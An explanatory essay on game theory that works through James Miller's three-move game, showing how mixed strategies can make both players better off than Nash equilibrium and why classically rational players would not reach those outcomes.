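# Mixed strategies that leave both players better off than Nash equilibrium, and whether correlation or commitment can secure them

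## A one-shot game in which both players could do better

Game theory studies decisions whose results also depend on what other people decide. Its best-known concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This makes an equilibrium stable, but not necessarily good for the players. The usual illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* treats as typical, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting gives each player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1, although both would have got 3 by cooperating.

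In the prisoner's dilemma, a single pair of moves would leave both players better off than they are in equilibrium. In some other games no single pair would, but randomising between moves in the right proportions would. The economist James Miller posed a small game of this kind in 2014 that can be solved by hand.

### The rules

Player One moves first and picks A, B or C. Picking A ends the game. Otherwise, Player Two picks X or Y, knowing that Player One picked B or C but not which. The table gives the payoffs, Player One's first.

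| | Player Two picks X | Player Two picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Player One picks A | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player One picks B | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Player One picks C | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |

The two entries in the top row are the same because Player Two never gets to move there. A table like this is a game's normal form. It leaves out the order of moves, so each column stands for a plan by Player Two ("if I get to move, I will pick X"). Miller thinks the order of moves causes problems so serious that the game has no solution, but the table is enough to find the payoffs and the equilibria.

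Player One would like to pick C while Player Two picks Y, for a payoff of 6. Player Two would like to guess Player One's choice correctly, playing Y against B and X against C. Player One also has a safe option, which gives Player One 3 and Player Two nothing.

The players meet once, they cannot communicate, and nothing that happens afterwards matters to either of them. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) assumes similar conditions, with each participant acting independently and without collaboration or communication. Each player cares only about their own payoff and is rational in the classical sense: they maximise their expected payoff at the moment of choice, and they treat the other player's choice as unaffected by their own. Some decision theorists reject this last assumption.

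All of this is common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than both players knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose students each know that the instructor will be late, though each may think that nobody else knows. If one of them says it out loud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Miller's game, Player One's choice depends on a guess about Player Two's reasoning, which is a guess about Player One, so what the players know about each other's knowledge also matters.

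### Mixing and replying

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own moves. Each player draws a move from their own distribution, independently of the other. The special case of picking one move for certain is called a pure strategy. *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) describes two ways of understanding a mixed strategy. In the first, the player actually randomises, like a footballer who kicks penalties left or right unpredictably so that the goalkeeper cannot exploit a habit. In the second, the player does something definite, and the probabilities describe everyone else's uncertainty about it. The first interpretation is the one to use when calculating what the players stand to gain, because a payoff that depends on Player One picking B half the time is only available if Player One does so.

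The expected payoff of a pair of mixed strategies is the average of the payoffs in the table, weighted by how likely each cell is. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the probabilities that Player One picks A, B and C, and *y* for the probability that Player Two picks Y when given the move. Because the draws are independent, the probability of a cell is the product of the two players' probabilities, and the expected payoffs are

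- Player One: 3*a* + 2*b* + 6*cy*
- Player Two: 2*by* + *c*(1 − *y*)

A joint randomisation, which is a probability distribution over pairs of moves, is more general because it can tie both players' moves to the same random event. Suppose both players see the same coin toss, and play B and Y on heads and C and X on tails. No two independent mixtures could produce this distribution. If Player One picks B half the time and Player Two independently picks Y half the time, they also play B and X a quarter of the time, and C and Y another quarter.

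A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the other player. Player Two earns 2*b* from Y and *c* from X, so Y is the best response if B is more than half as likely as C. Player One earns 3 from A, 2 from B, and 6*y* from C, so A is best if *y* is below 1/2 and C is best if it is above. At exactly 1/2, A, C, and any mixture of the two do equally well.

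B is never a best response because it yields 2 against both X and Y, while A yields 3. A therefore strictly dominates B. According to Manea's *Game Theory* (2016), one strategy strictly dominates another if its payoff is strictly higher against every possible strategy of the other players.

### The equilibria

A Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. He also described two ways to find equilibria. One is to eliminate dominated strategies, since no equilibrium can contain them. The other is to assume that an equilibrium has a certain feature and derive a contradiction. Solving Miller's game takes one step of each kind.

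A strictly dominates B, so *b* = 0 in every equilibrium.

Suppose *c* is above zero in some equilibrium. With B ruled out, Player Two earns *c* by picking X and nothing by picking Y, so Player Two picks X for certain. But against X, Player One earns 0 from C and 3 from A, so a strategy that sometimes picks C is not a best response. This contradicts the supposition, so *c* = 0 and Player One picks A for certain.

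If Player One picks A, Player Two gets 0 under any plan, so every plan is a best response. But Player One must have no reason to switch to C, which requires 6*y* ≤ 3. The equilibria are therefore all the pairs in which Player One picks A and Player Two would pick X with probability at least 1/2. There are infinitely many of them, and all give payoffs of (3, 0).

The players can reach the same result by reasoning about each other. The prisoner's dilemma takes only one step, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. Manea changes a single payoff, so that the first player gets 2 rather than 0 for cooperating with a defector. The other payoffs are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector. The first player's best move now depends on the second player's, so he has to work out that the second will never cooperate. Miller's game requires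 one more step. Player One sees that A beats B. Player Two, knowing that Player One is rational, concludes that a choice other than A must have been C, and plans to pick X. Player One anticipates this and chooses A instead of C, getting 3.

Both players do poorly in equilibrium. Each gets only their security level, which is the highest expected payoff they can guarantee whatever the other player does. Player One can guarantee 3 by picking A, and no more than 3, because Player One's three moves give 3, 2 and 0 against X. Player Two can guarantee only 0, because Player One may always pick A.

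### What both could have had

Suppose Player One tosses a fair coin to choose between B and C, and Player Two picks Y. Player One gets 2 half the time and 6 half the time, for an expected payoff of 4. Player Two gets 2 half the time and 0 half the time, for an expected payoff of 1. Both do better than in equilibrium, where Player One gets 3 and Player Two gets 0.

This is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one player better off and neither worse off, and it is strict because both gain. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain the idea by supposing that you receive every player's payoff, each in a different currency, without knowing the exchange rates. You usually cannot tell which of two results is worth more, but you can when one contains at least as much of every currency and more of at least one.

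No cell of the table gives both players more than their equilibrium payoffs of (3, 0). Only C against Y gives Player One more than 3, and Player Two still gets 0 there. For both players to gain, at least one of them has to randomise.

On a graph with Player One's payoff on the horizontal axis and Player Two's on the vertical axis, all the payoff pairs that joint randomisations can produce form a quadrilateral with corners at the payoffs of BY, CY, BX and CX. The payoff of A lies on its lower edge.

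```
2.0 |           BY
1.5 |     .           *
1.0 CX                      *
0.5 |     .                       *
0.0 |           BX----A-----------------CY
    0     1     2     3     4     5     6
```

The Pareto frontier is the set of payoff pairs in this figure that have no Pareto improvement. It is the sloping edge from BY, at (2, 2), to CY, at (6, 0), and the stars mark points on it. On that edge, Player Two's payoff equals 3 minus half of Player One's.

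The proof uses the sum of Player One's payoff and twice Player Two's. This total is 6 at BY and CY, 3 at A, and 2 at BX and CX. Randomising averages these totals, so it cannot produce more than 6. Any Pareto improvement raises the total, so a pair that already totals 6 has none. Any pair with a smaller total can be improved. If it gives Player One 2 or more, the point directly above it on the edge is better for Player Two and no worse for Player One. If it gives Player One less than 2, (2, 2) is better for Player One and no worse for Player Two.

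The proof also shows how the players must play to reach the frontier. Only BY and CY reach a total of 6, so Player One must never pick A and Player Two must always pick Y. If Player One then picks C with probability *q* and B otherwise, the payoffs are 2 + 4*q* for Player One and 2 − 2*q* for Player Two. The coin toss is the case *q* = 1/2.

Player One can guarantee a payoff of 3, so has no interest in points on the frontier that give less. Setting 2 + 4*q* equal to 3 gives *q* = 1/4 and the point (3, 3/2). The part of the frontier that gives both players at least their security levels therefore runs from (3, 3/2) to (6, 0). Compared with equilibrium, only Player Two gains at (3, 3/2), and only Player One gains at (6, 0). Both gain at every point in between.

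Some strict improvements lie below the frontier too. If Player One picks C and Player Two picks Y with probability 2/3, the payoffs are 4 and 1/3. Both players prefer that to (3, 0), but the coin toss gives Player One the same 4 and Player Two three times as much. In the plot, the strict improvements on equilibrium fill the triangle with corners (3, 0), (3, 3/2) and (6, 0), except for its left and lower edges.

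### What the numbers mean

The payoffs are utilities, not sums of money. A utility is a number that represents how much a person prefers one thing to another, including gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy a short list of conditions, one can assign numbers to the outcomes so that this person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. One of the conditions is transitivity, which means that anyone who weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.

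The utilities in the table therefore already account for any dislike of risk. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare an even chance of two million or nothing with 999,999 for certain. If the figures were money, most people would take the certain sum. If they are utilities, the gamble is better by definition, because its expected value is a million. Similarly, the 3 that Player One gets from A is midway between the 0 and the 6 that C can bring, which means that Player One is indifferent between A and a fair coin toss for C's two results. Caution is therefore no reason for Player One to prefer a sure 3 to the coin toss between B and C, which averages 4. If Player One had that preference, the table would contain different numbers.

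Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result fixes each player's utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero, so a player's payoffs describe the same preferences if they are all multiplied by the same positive number or the same constant is added to each. Multiplying Player Two's payoffs by 100 in Miller's game would therefore leave the game the same. A would still dominate B, Player Two would still prefer Y exactly when B is more than half as likely as C, and the equilibria would be the same pairs of strategies. The frontier would still consist of mixtures of BY and CY, though its equation would put Player Two's payoff at 300 minus 50 times Player One's.

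Advice to maximise the sum of the two players' payoffs, however, depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. In the original table the largest total is 6, at CY, so Player One would be told to play C. After the multiplication, CY still totals 6 but BY totals 202, so the advice would be to play B. The coin toss's payoffs of 4 and 1 also don't show that Player One gets the larger share, because subtracting 3 from all of Player One's payoffs makes the pair 1 and 1 without changing either player's preferences.

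Comparisons within one player's payoffs hold however the scale is set. Going from 3 to 4 is a gain for Player One, and it is a third of the gain from 3 to 6. Nash thought such comparisons were enough to work with even where players can make enforceable agreements, and he called it unnecessarily restrictive to assume that different players' payoffs are comparable.

Three questions remain about the stretch of frontier between (3, 3/2) and (6, 0). Can two players who choose separately reach it, whether by each mixing alone, by watching a common random signal, or by committing themselves beforehand? If classically rational players cannot, what stops them, given that both can see what they are losing? And if they could reach it, which point would they choose? Player One wants *q* as high as possible and Player Two wants it low. People who have thought about Miller's game have proposed several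 values, and adding up the payoffs cannot settle the choice, because the two players' payoffs have no common unit.

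## What independent mixing can achieve, and why mixed equilibria usually fall short

In Miller's game, the players can reach the frontier without a common signal. Player Two always plays Y on the frontier, so only Player One needs to randomise, by mixing B and C.

Player One can also mix in some A, which moves the payoffs back towards (3, 0). If Player Two always plays Y, Player One's mixtures cover the triangle with corners (3, 0), (2, 2) and (6, 0), which contains every strict improvement on equilibrium. Separate mixing can therefore achieve every improvement that joint randomisation can, though private signals might still affect what the players are willing to do.

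Player Two can randomise instead, as in the profile with payoffs (4, 1/3). If Player One always picks C and Player Two picks Y with probability *y*, the payoffs are (6*y*, 1 − *y*), and any *y* strictly between 1/2 and 1 leaves both players better off than in equilibrium. But this way of sharing is always wasteful, because Player Two gets only a third of the 3(1 − *y*) available on the frontier when Player One gets 6*y*.

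The waste comes from leaving out B, which a classically rational Player One never plays. When Player Two plays Y, Player One loses 4 by playing B instead of C, and Player Two gains 2. When Player One plays C and Player Two switches from Y to X, Player One loses 6 and Player Two gains only 1. Player One therefore loses 2 for each point Player Two gains through B, compared with 6 through the switch to X.

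Separate mixing cannot reach some payoff pairs in this game. A shared coin toss between BY and CX would give (1, 3/2), but with separate mixing Player Two can get at most 5/6 when Player One gets 1. This doesn't matter here, because Player One would never accept 1 when A guarantees 3.

### A game in which a shared coin does better

The frontier in Miller's game is easy to reach because BY and CY are in the same column, so Player Two can stay in that column while Player One mixes between the rows. In the usual story for Battle of the Sexes, a couple would rather go out together than separately, but one prefers the ballet and the other boxing. The two best cells in that game share neither a row nor a column.

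| | Second player picks ballet | Second player picks boxing |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks ballet | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player picks boxing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Write *p* for the probability that the first player picks ballet and *r* for the probability that the second does. Their expected payoffs are

- First player: 2*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)
- Second player: *pr* + 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

The game has two pure equilibria, in which both players go to the ballet or both go to the boxing, and one mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, the first player is indifferent between the two events if 2*r* = 1 − *r*, so *r* = 1/3, and the second is indifferent if *p* = 2(1 − *p*), so *p* = 2/3. Each player picks their own favourite two times in three, so they meet only four times in nine.

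| How they choose | Chance of meeting | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 2/3, 2/3 |
| Each tosses their own fair coin | 1/2 | 3/4, 3/4 |
| Both follow one shared coin | 1 | 3/2, 3/2 |
| Both always go to the ballet | 1 | 2, 1 |

Both players do better by flipping separate fair coins than in the mixed equilibrium, but a single shared coin gives each of them 3/2 on average, twice as much as separate coins. Independent mixing cannot match this. The two payoffs add up to 3 when the players meet and 0 when they don't, so both can average 3/2 only if they always meet. Players who choose independently always meet only if both always go to the same place, and then the payoffs are (2, 1) or (1, 2).

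A set of points is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The payoffs available through joint randomisation always form a convex set, because the players can use a random device to choose between any two plans and so get a weighted average of the two results. Independent mixing does not allow this. Halfway between "both pick ballet" and "both pick boxing", each player independently picks ballet half the time, so they go to different events half the time, which never happens under either original plan.

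*Non-Classical Rules in Quantum Games* uses S₁ and S₂ for the players' sets of moves and Δ(S) for the set of probability distributions over a set S. A pair of mixed strategies belongs to Δ(S₁) × Δ(S₂), and a joint randomisation belongs to Δ(S₁ × S₂). When each player has two moves, a pair of mixed strategies has two free numbers (*p* and *r*) and a joint randomisation has three.

The dent in Battle of the Sexes is deep. For a given chance *pr* that both go to the ballet, the chance that both go to the boxing is highest when *p* and *r* are equal. The best payoffs from independent mixing therefore lie on the curve where *p* = *r*, which runs from (1, 2) down through (3/4, 3/4) and up to (2, 1). At every point between the ends of the curve, one of the pure equilibria would give both players more. So without a shared signal, the couple's Pareto frontier is just two points, each favouring one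 of them, and the most they can get with equal payoffs is 3/4 each.

### Small changes that help both players

The couple's mixed equilibrium leaves both worse off than if each flipped their own coin, for a reason that applies to most mixed equilibria. A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent between the moves in the mixture, or they would drop the worse one. They can therefore shift probability between these moves without lowering their own payoff, as long as the other player's mixture stays the same. The shift usually changes the other player's payoff, so each player can usually help the other without losing anything. If both make small shifts at once, each loses almost nothing by their own shift.

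In Battle of the Sexes, the favour is to go to one's own favourite event less often. Suppose the first player lowers *p* from 2/3 to 1/2 while the second stays at *r* = 1/3. The first player's payoff stays at 2/3, and the second player's rises from 2/3 to 5/6. If both players make a concession of size *e*, so that *p* = 2/3 − *e* and *r* = 1/3 + *e*, each of them gets

2/3 + *e* − 3*e*²

The *e* term is what each player gains from the other's concession. The 3*e*² term is what each loses because both change at once, and it hardly matters when *e* is small. At *e* = 0.01, each player gains 0.01 and loses 0.0003. The payoff is highest at *e* = 1/6, where both players mix 50–50 and each gets 3/4.

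The same reasoning works when players have more moves. If both players change their strategies slightly, each player's payoff depends, to a first approximation, only on the other's change. Both can therefore gain unless at least one of them has no influence on the other's payoff.

At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, neither player can help the other by changing strategy alone. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins 1 from the second if the sides match and loses 1 if they don't. If *p* and *r* are now the probabilities that the first and second players show heads, the first player's expected payoff is (2*p* − 1)(2*r* − 1) and the second player's is the negative of that. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. If the first player does so, the second player's choice makes no difference to either payoff, and the same holds with the roles reversed.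 Neither player can do the other a favour at the equilibria of any other zero-sum game either, because each player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so a change that leaves one payoff the same also leaves the other the same.

Matching Pennies loses this property if someone outside the game pays the second player 1 whenever the first player shows heads. The second player's own choice does not affect this bonus, so the equilibrium is still 50–50, now with payoffs of (0, 1/2). But the first player can now help the second by showing heads more often, and the second can give back part of the bonus by letting the first win more often. If the first player always shows heads and the second does so with probability 5/8, the payoffs are 1/4 and 3/4, which is better for both.

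Something similar happens in Miller's game, even though Player One does not mix in equilibrium. In the equilibrium where Player Two would pick Y with probability exactly 1/2, Player One is indifferent between A and C, and can help Player Two without lowering its own payoff by playing C with some probability *c*. Player Two can then help Player One by raising the probability of Y to 1/2 + *e*. The payoffs become 3 + 6*ce* and *c*(1/2 − *e*), which are better for both players than (3, 0) for any positive *c* and any *e* between 0 and 1/2. Setting *c* = 1 and *e* = 1/6 gives the payoffs (4, 1/3). Small changes are not enough when starting from the equilibria where Player Two would pick Y less than half the time, because Player One gains by moving away from A only once the probability of Y exceeds 1/2.

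### How often equilibria are efficient

Pradeep Dubey proved a general version of this result in *Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (1986), first circulated as a working paper in 1983. Generically, meaning for all but a negligible set of payoffs, an equilibrium can be Pareto optimal only if at least one player uses a pure strategy. An arbitrarily small change in the payoffs can destroy the exceptions, such as Matching Pennies. In a two-player game with no ties, a player who faces a pure strategy has a single best reply, so a Pareto optimal equilibrium generically requires both players to use pure strategies. Even a pure equilibrium may not be Pareto optimal, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where it is bad for both players.

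Miller's table is one of the exceptions because its top row contains a tie. A theorem about generic tables therefore does not apply to it, and we have to compare the payoffs directly to determine whether its equilibria are efficient.

The exceptions are mixed equilibria that are also strong Nash equilibria, which in a two-player game means that no other pair of mixed strategies makes both players strictly better off. In *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium*, Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm (2013) prove that in any such equilibrium, the payoff pairs of all the cells played with positive probability lie on a single straight line.

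For a game with two moves each, the proof combines the players' indifference with the conditions for Pareto efficiency. Together these require the four payoff pairs to be the corners of a parallelogram. A mixed equilibrium uses all four cells, so unless the parallelogram is flat, the equilibrium payoffs fall strictly inside it and some point on an edge is better for both players. The equilibrium can therefore be efficient only if all four payoff pairs lie on one line. They do in Matching Pennies, where the only payoff pairs are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but not in Battle of the Sexes, where they are (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 0).

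When the payoffs lie on a line, a shared random signal cannot extend the frontier of the game restricted to those moves. A shared signal therefore tends not to help in games with efficient mixed equilibria. Gatti and colleagues also show that the exceptions can involve many moves, by constructing games whose only strong equilibrium mixes over half of each player's moves. But the exceptions seem rare in the games that researchers commonly use. In the games from GAMUT, a standard collection for testing equilibrium-finding software, an earlier algorithm found strong equilibria only in those that had a pure one.

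These theorems leave open how often pure equilibria are efficient. In *Cooperation and self-interest*, Cohen (1998) filled in payoff tables at random, drawing every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution. He then asked how likely a pure equilibrium is to be Pareto optimal among the pure profiles, meaning that no other cell of the table is better for everyone.

When each player has two moves, only the cell diagonally opposite the equilibrium can be better for both. In each of the other two cells, one player has deviated alone and is worse off, by the definition of equilibrium. Each player's equilibrium payoff is the higher of two random draws, and the payoff in the opposite cell is a third draw, which exceeds both with probability 1/3. This happens for both players with probability 1/9, so the equilibrium is Pareto optimal among the cells with probability 8/9.

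Larger tables have more cells that might be better. Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, gives the formula for any number of players and moves. For two players with *m* moves each, it is the average of

(1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*))^((*m* − 1)²)

where *x* and *y* are the two equilibrium payoffs, each distributed as the highest of *m* draws between 0 and 1. The expression in the outer brackets is the chance that a given cell fails to be better for both, and (*m* − 1)² is the number of cells outside the equilibrium's row and column. The probability works out at about 0.80 for three moves each and 0.75 for four, and it approaches 0.60 as the number of moves grows. For any fixed number of players, it has a lower bound of 1/*e*, or about 0.37, in the limit of many moves. So on this test, pure self-interest remains compatible with efficiency in a fair share of cases however large the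 table gets.

The independence of the two players' payoffs matters a lot here. In a random zero-sum game, Taylor notes, every pure equilibrium is Pareto optimal. If the two players always receive the same payoff, the probability that a pure equilibrium is Pareto optimal is (2*m* − 1)/*m*², which is 3/4 for two moves each and only 19% for ten. Although their interests are identical, the players can get stuck at a cell that has the highest payoff in its row and column but not in the whole table.

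With many players who all have the same number of moves, the probability approaches 1. This is only limited reassurance, because an alternative that harms even one player doesn't count as a Pareto improvement. *Efficiency of equilibria in games with random payoffs* (2020) measures efficiency by the players' average payoff instead. As the number of players grows, the best possible average, the average in the best pure equilibrium and the average in the worst each converge to a fixed value.

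The probabilities above for random tables are too high for present purposes, because they compare pure equilibria only with other pure profiles. In Miller's game, no cell gives both players more than the equilibrium payoffs of (3, 0), but many mixtures do. A random two-player game may also have no pure equilibrium. The chance of this is one in eight when each player has two moves, and it approaches 1/*e* as the number of moves grows. Every equilibrium is then mixed, and Dubey's result implies that it is inefficient with probability 1.

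Cohen also simulated games in which payoffs can be averaged over moves and added across players, so mixed equilibria count too. As the number of moves increased, equilibria rapidly became less likely to reach the highest possible total payoff. The gain from cooperating shrank relative to the best equilibrium but rose dramatically relative to the worst. However, adding players' payoffs assumes a common unit, which Miller's players do not have.

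### What happens when players learn

*Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) argues that people who play a game many times tend not to get stuck at bad mixed equilibria. In the paper's model, players gradually adjust their mixtures towards a smoothed best response, which puts the most weight on the moves with the highest payoffs but keeps some weight on the others. Players know their own payoffs but not each other's, and they do not try to influence how the others learn.

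Whether this process settles at a mixed equilibrium depends on how each player's incentives respond to the other's choices. In Battle of the Sexes, a rise in *r* makes ballet more attractive to the first player, and a rise in *p* makes it more attractive to the second. If both drift a little towards ballet, each has a reason to drift further. They end up at one of the pure equilibria, either of which is better for both players than the mixed one. In Matching Pennies, the first player wants to match the second, while the second wants to avoid a match, so the two mixtures circle around 50–50.

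So and Ma make this precise with a matrix of cross effects, which record how each player's incentives change with the other players' mixtures. They call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the matrix's eigenvalues are purely imaginary and remain so however the players' ways of learning rescale it. Imaginary eigenvalues mean that the players' mixtures circle the equilibrium, and an eigenvalue with a positive real part means that they move away from it. With two players and two moves each, the eigenvalues are, up to positive scaling, plus and minus the square root of the product of the two cross effects. The cross effects are 3 and 3 in Battle of the Sexes, so one eigenvalue is positive. They are 4 and −4 in Matching Pennies, so both eigenvalues are imaginary.

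Their main theorem is that if a mixed equilibrium lies in a region where the matrix is uniformly stable, it is weakly Pareto optimal compared with nearby strategies, up to strategic equivalence. Weakly Pareto optimal means that no alternative makes every player strictly better off. They also state the converse, that an equilibrium which is not uniformly stable is not Pareto optimal in this sense. Smoothed learning can settle arbitrarily close to an equilibrium in a uniformly stable region if the players adjust slowly enough. If an equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some forms of smoothed learning never settle there, however slowly the players adjust.

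The phrase "up to strategic equivalence" is an important qualification. Two games are strategically equivalent if they differ only by payments that the recipient cannot influence, like the bonus added to Matching Pennies above. Because the learning process does not respond to such payments, So and Ma have to remove them before testing for Pareto optimality. Learning behaves the same in Matching Pennies with or without the bonus, and the equilibrium with the bonus passes their test even though both players could move from (0, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4).

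The concessions in Battle of the Sexes show the same gap. Each player's payoff there was 2/3 + *e* − 3*e*². The test counts only the loss of 3*e*², because each player receives the gain of *e* whatever they do. The equilibrium still fails the test, because both players would gain by moving towards the same event. So Dubey's result and this one concern different parts of the payoffs. A mixed equilibrium that players can learn may still leave both of them worse off than they could be.

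The theorem also applies only to mixed equilibria. Learning can settle firmly at a pure equilibrium that is bad for everyone, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. And Miller's players meet only once, so they cannot learn from play.

### Games in which caution beats equilibrium

In some games, both players would do better than in equilibrium simply by playing safe. A maximin strategy is one that guarantees a player their security level. It is the natural way to play if one expects the other player to do as much damage as possible, and choosing it requires knowing only one's own payoffs. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, compare it with equilibrium play in games where the players' interests are not opposed. One of their examples has these payoffs:

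| | Column picks x | Column picks y | Column picks z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row picks x | 7, 7 | 9, 4 | 0, 8 |
| Row picks y | 4, 9 | 8, 8 | 7, 4 |
| Row picks z | 8, 0 | 4, 7 | 3, 3 |

The only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Each player picks x half the time and y and z a quarter of the time each. Against this mixture, every move has an expected payoff of 5.75. For x, this is half of 7 plus a quarter of 9.

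The maximin strategy is to pick y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. It yields 5.5 against x, 6.5 against y and 5.5 against z, so it guarantees at least 5.5. A maximin guarantee can never exceed the equilibrium payoff, and here it is lower. But players do better than this worst case when both use the maximin strategy. Neither ever picks x, so each gets 5/8 of 6.5 plus 3/8 of 5.5, which is 6.125. This is more than the equilibrium payoff, and it requires no signal or agreement.

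A maximin player also earns slightly more than an opponent who sticks to the equilibrium mixture, 5.75 against 5.625. Hargreaves Heap and Seven take this as evidence that competition need not weed out players who follow rules other than equilibrium play. However, their comparison treats each player's strategy as fixed. A player who knew that the other was using maximin could pick y and get 7.625, so two maximin players are not in equilibrium.

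Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that games like this one, in which maximin play is strictly better for both players than every Nash equilibrium, exist for every table size where both players have at least two moves and at least one has three or more. At each of these sizes, such games make up a set of positive volume, and with negligible exceptions the ranking survives small changes to the payoffs. Across all symmetric three-by-three games with ranked payoffs, however, they find that neither maximin nor Nash play does better on balance.

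When each player has only two moves, maximin play can never beat every equilibrium. In Battle of the Sexes, the first player's maximin strategy is to pick ballet one time in three, which guarantees 2/3. The second player can guarantee the same by picking ballet two times in three. If both do this, they get 2/3 each, which is the same as the mixed equilibrium gives them and less than either pure equilibrium does. The maximin mixtures are safer than the mixed equilibrium, though, because the first player's equilibrium mixture yields only 1/3 if the second player always picks boxing.

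Maximin play does not beat equilibrium in Miller's game, although the game is large enough for that to be possible. Player One can guarantee 3 only by picking A every time, and then Player Two gets 0 whatever they had planned. To do better, Player One has to give up that guarantee and rely on Player Two to pick Y more than half the time.

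## Why a classically rational player refuses the improvement

Classical game theory predicts that Player One will not rely on Player Two in this way. The prediction follows from three premises:

1. Each player does whatever maximises their own expected payoff at the moment of choice.
2. Neither player's choice depends on what the other one chooses.
3. Both of these facts are common knowledge.

If both players expect a certain pair of strategies, but one would gain by switching to another strategy, that player will switch, because only the payoff counts and switching does not change what the other player does. The other player can predict this, so they cannot both keep expecting the original pair. They can both keep expecting a pair only if neither player would gain by switching alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In Miller's game, every Nash equilibrium gives payoffs of (3, 0).

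### How the improvements fall apart

In the improvement with payoffs (4, 1/3), Player One picks C and Player Two picks Y with probability 2/3. Player One has no reason to switch to A, which would yield only 3. But against C, Player Two gets 1 from X and 0 from Y, so Player Two gains by playing X more often. Once the probability of X exceeds 1/2, Player One gets less than 3 from C and prefers A.

Player Two would benefit from stopping just short of that point. If Player Two picked Y 51% of the time and Player One still picked C, the payoffs would be 3.06 for Player One and 0.49 for Player Two. But Player One has already moved by the time Player Two chooses, so Player Two gains nothing by holding back at that stage and does better by picking X for certain, getting 1.

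In the coin toss between B and C, which pays (4, 1), Player One is tempted to deviate. Player Two is content to pick Y, which pays 1 against the coin toss, while X pays 1/2. But when the coin lands on B, Player One gets 2 by obeying it, 3 by picking A instead, and 6 by picking C. Player One therefore never wants to play B, and picks C however the coin lands. Player Two foresees this and picks X, and against X Player One's best move is A.

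The other points on the frontier are no more stable. Player One must play B some of the time at every point except (6, 0), and at (6, 0) Player Two gets 0 from Y but could get 1 from X.

### Maximising and predicting

The payoffs should already include any value players place on sticking to a good plan. This answers a possible objection to the first premise, that decent people stick to such a plan. Farrell and Rabin note in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that when people play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes, they behave as if they wanted to cooperate whenever the other player does, but that preference also belongs in the payoffs. If Player One dislikes ignoring the coin, then 6 is too high a payoff for doing so. The dislike would have to lower that payoff by at least 4 for Player One to carry out a draw of B, and the game would then be different from Miller's.

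The independence premise is harder to state precisely, because rational players can also predict each other. If there is a right way to play and both players can work it out, Player One might reason, "If I am going to toss the coin, Player Two already expects it and will pick Y." The coin toss then seems to be worth 4, which is more than Player One would get from A.

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that game theory's usual assumptions, which he discussed in *The Theory of Rationality for Ideal Games* (1992), lead to this kind of reasoning. He attacked the assumption that a rational player expects the opponent to have foreseen whatever the player finally decides. He argued that, under this assumption, people should choose as if they were moving first and the opponent were watching. In a game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve,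 both would then drive straight on and crash. Gibbard, replying in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* (1992), agrees that this would be foolish but denies that it follows from the assumption.

He replies by distinguishing two kinds of conditional. "If I am going to toss the coin, Player Two expects me to" is about what Player One could infer on learning of their own decision. "If I were to toss the coin, Player Two would expect me to" is about what the toss would cause. Mutual prediction supports the first kind but not the second, which is the only kind that bears directly on what to do.

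Gibbard illustrates the difference with a man who is slow but reliable at arithmetic. He has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by marking the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He can truthfully think, "If I am going to conclude that the total is $130, then it is $130." Marking $130 for that reason would be wishful thinking, because the total is $125 whatever he marks, and a wrong answer pays nothing.

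If Player Two concludes that Player One will pick A or, failing that, C, Player Two plans to pick X. If Player One tossed the coin anyway, the toss would yield 2 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1.

Under Gibbard's version of the standard requirement, a strategy must do at least as well against the best reply to it as any alternative would. The coin toss fails because the best reply to it is Y, and against Y the toss yields 4 while C yields 6. The toss looks good only if one judges each strategy by its payoff against its own best reply, which is 4 for the toss and 3 for A. That comparison is right for a player who can commit first and show the other player the commitment. Some decision theorists also defend it for players who reason alike, which means rejecting the independence premise.

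### How much common knowledge settles

Common knowledge of rationality rules out fewer moves than one might expect. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce separately worked out which moves it allows. They called a move rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do, provided that belief gives weight only to rationalizable moves.

In the table for Miller's game, only B fails this test. Player One might pick C expecting Player Two to plan Y. Player Two might plan Y expecting Player One to pick A, since the plan then doesn't lower Player Two's payoff. Player One might pick A expecting Player Two to plan X, and Player Two might plan X expecting Player One to pick C. Each of these moves is reasonable given the belief behind it, so rational players could end up at C and Y if Player Two wrongly expects A.

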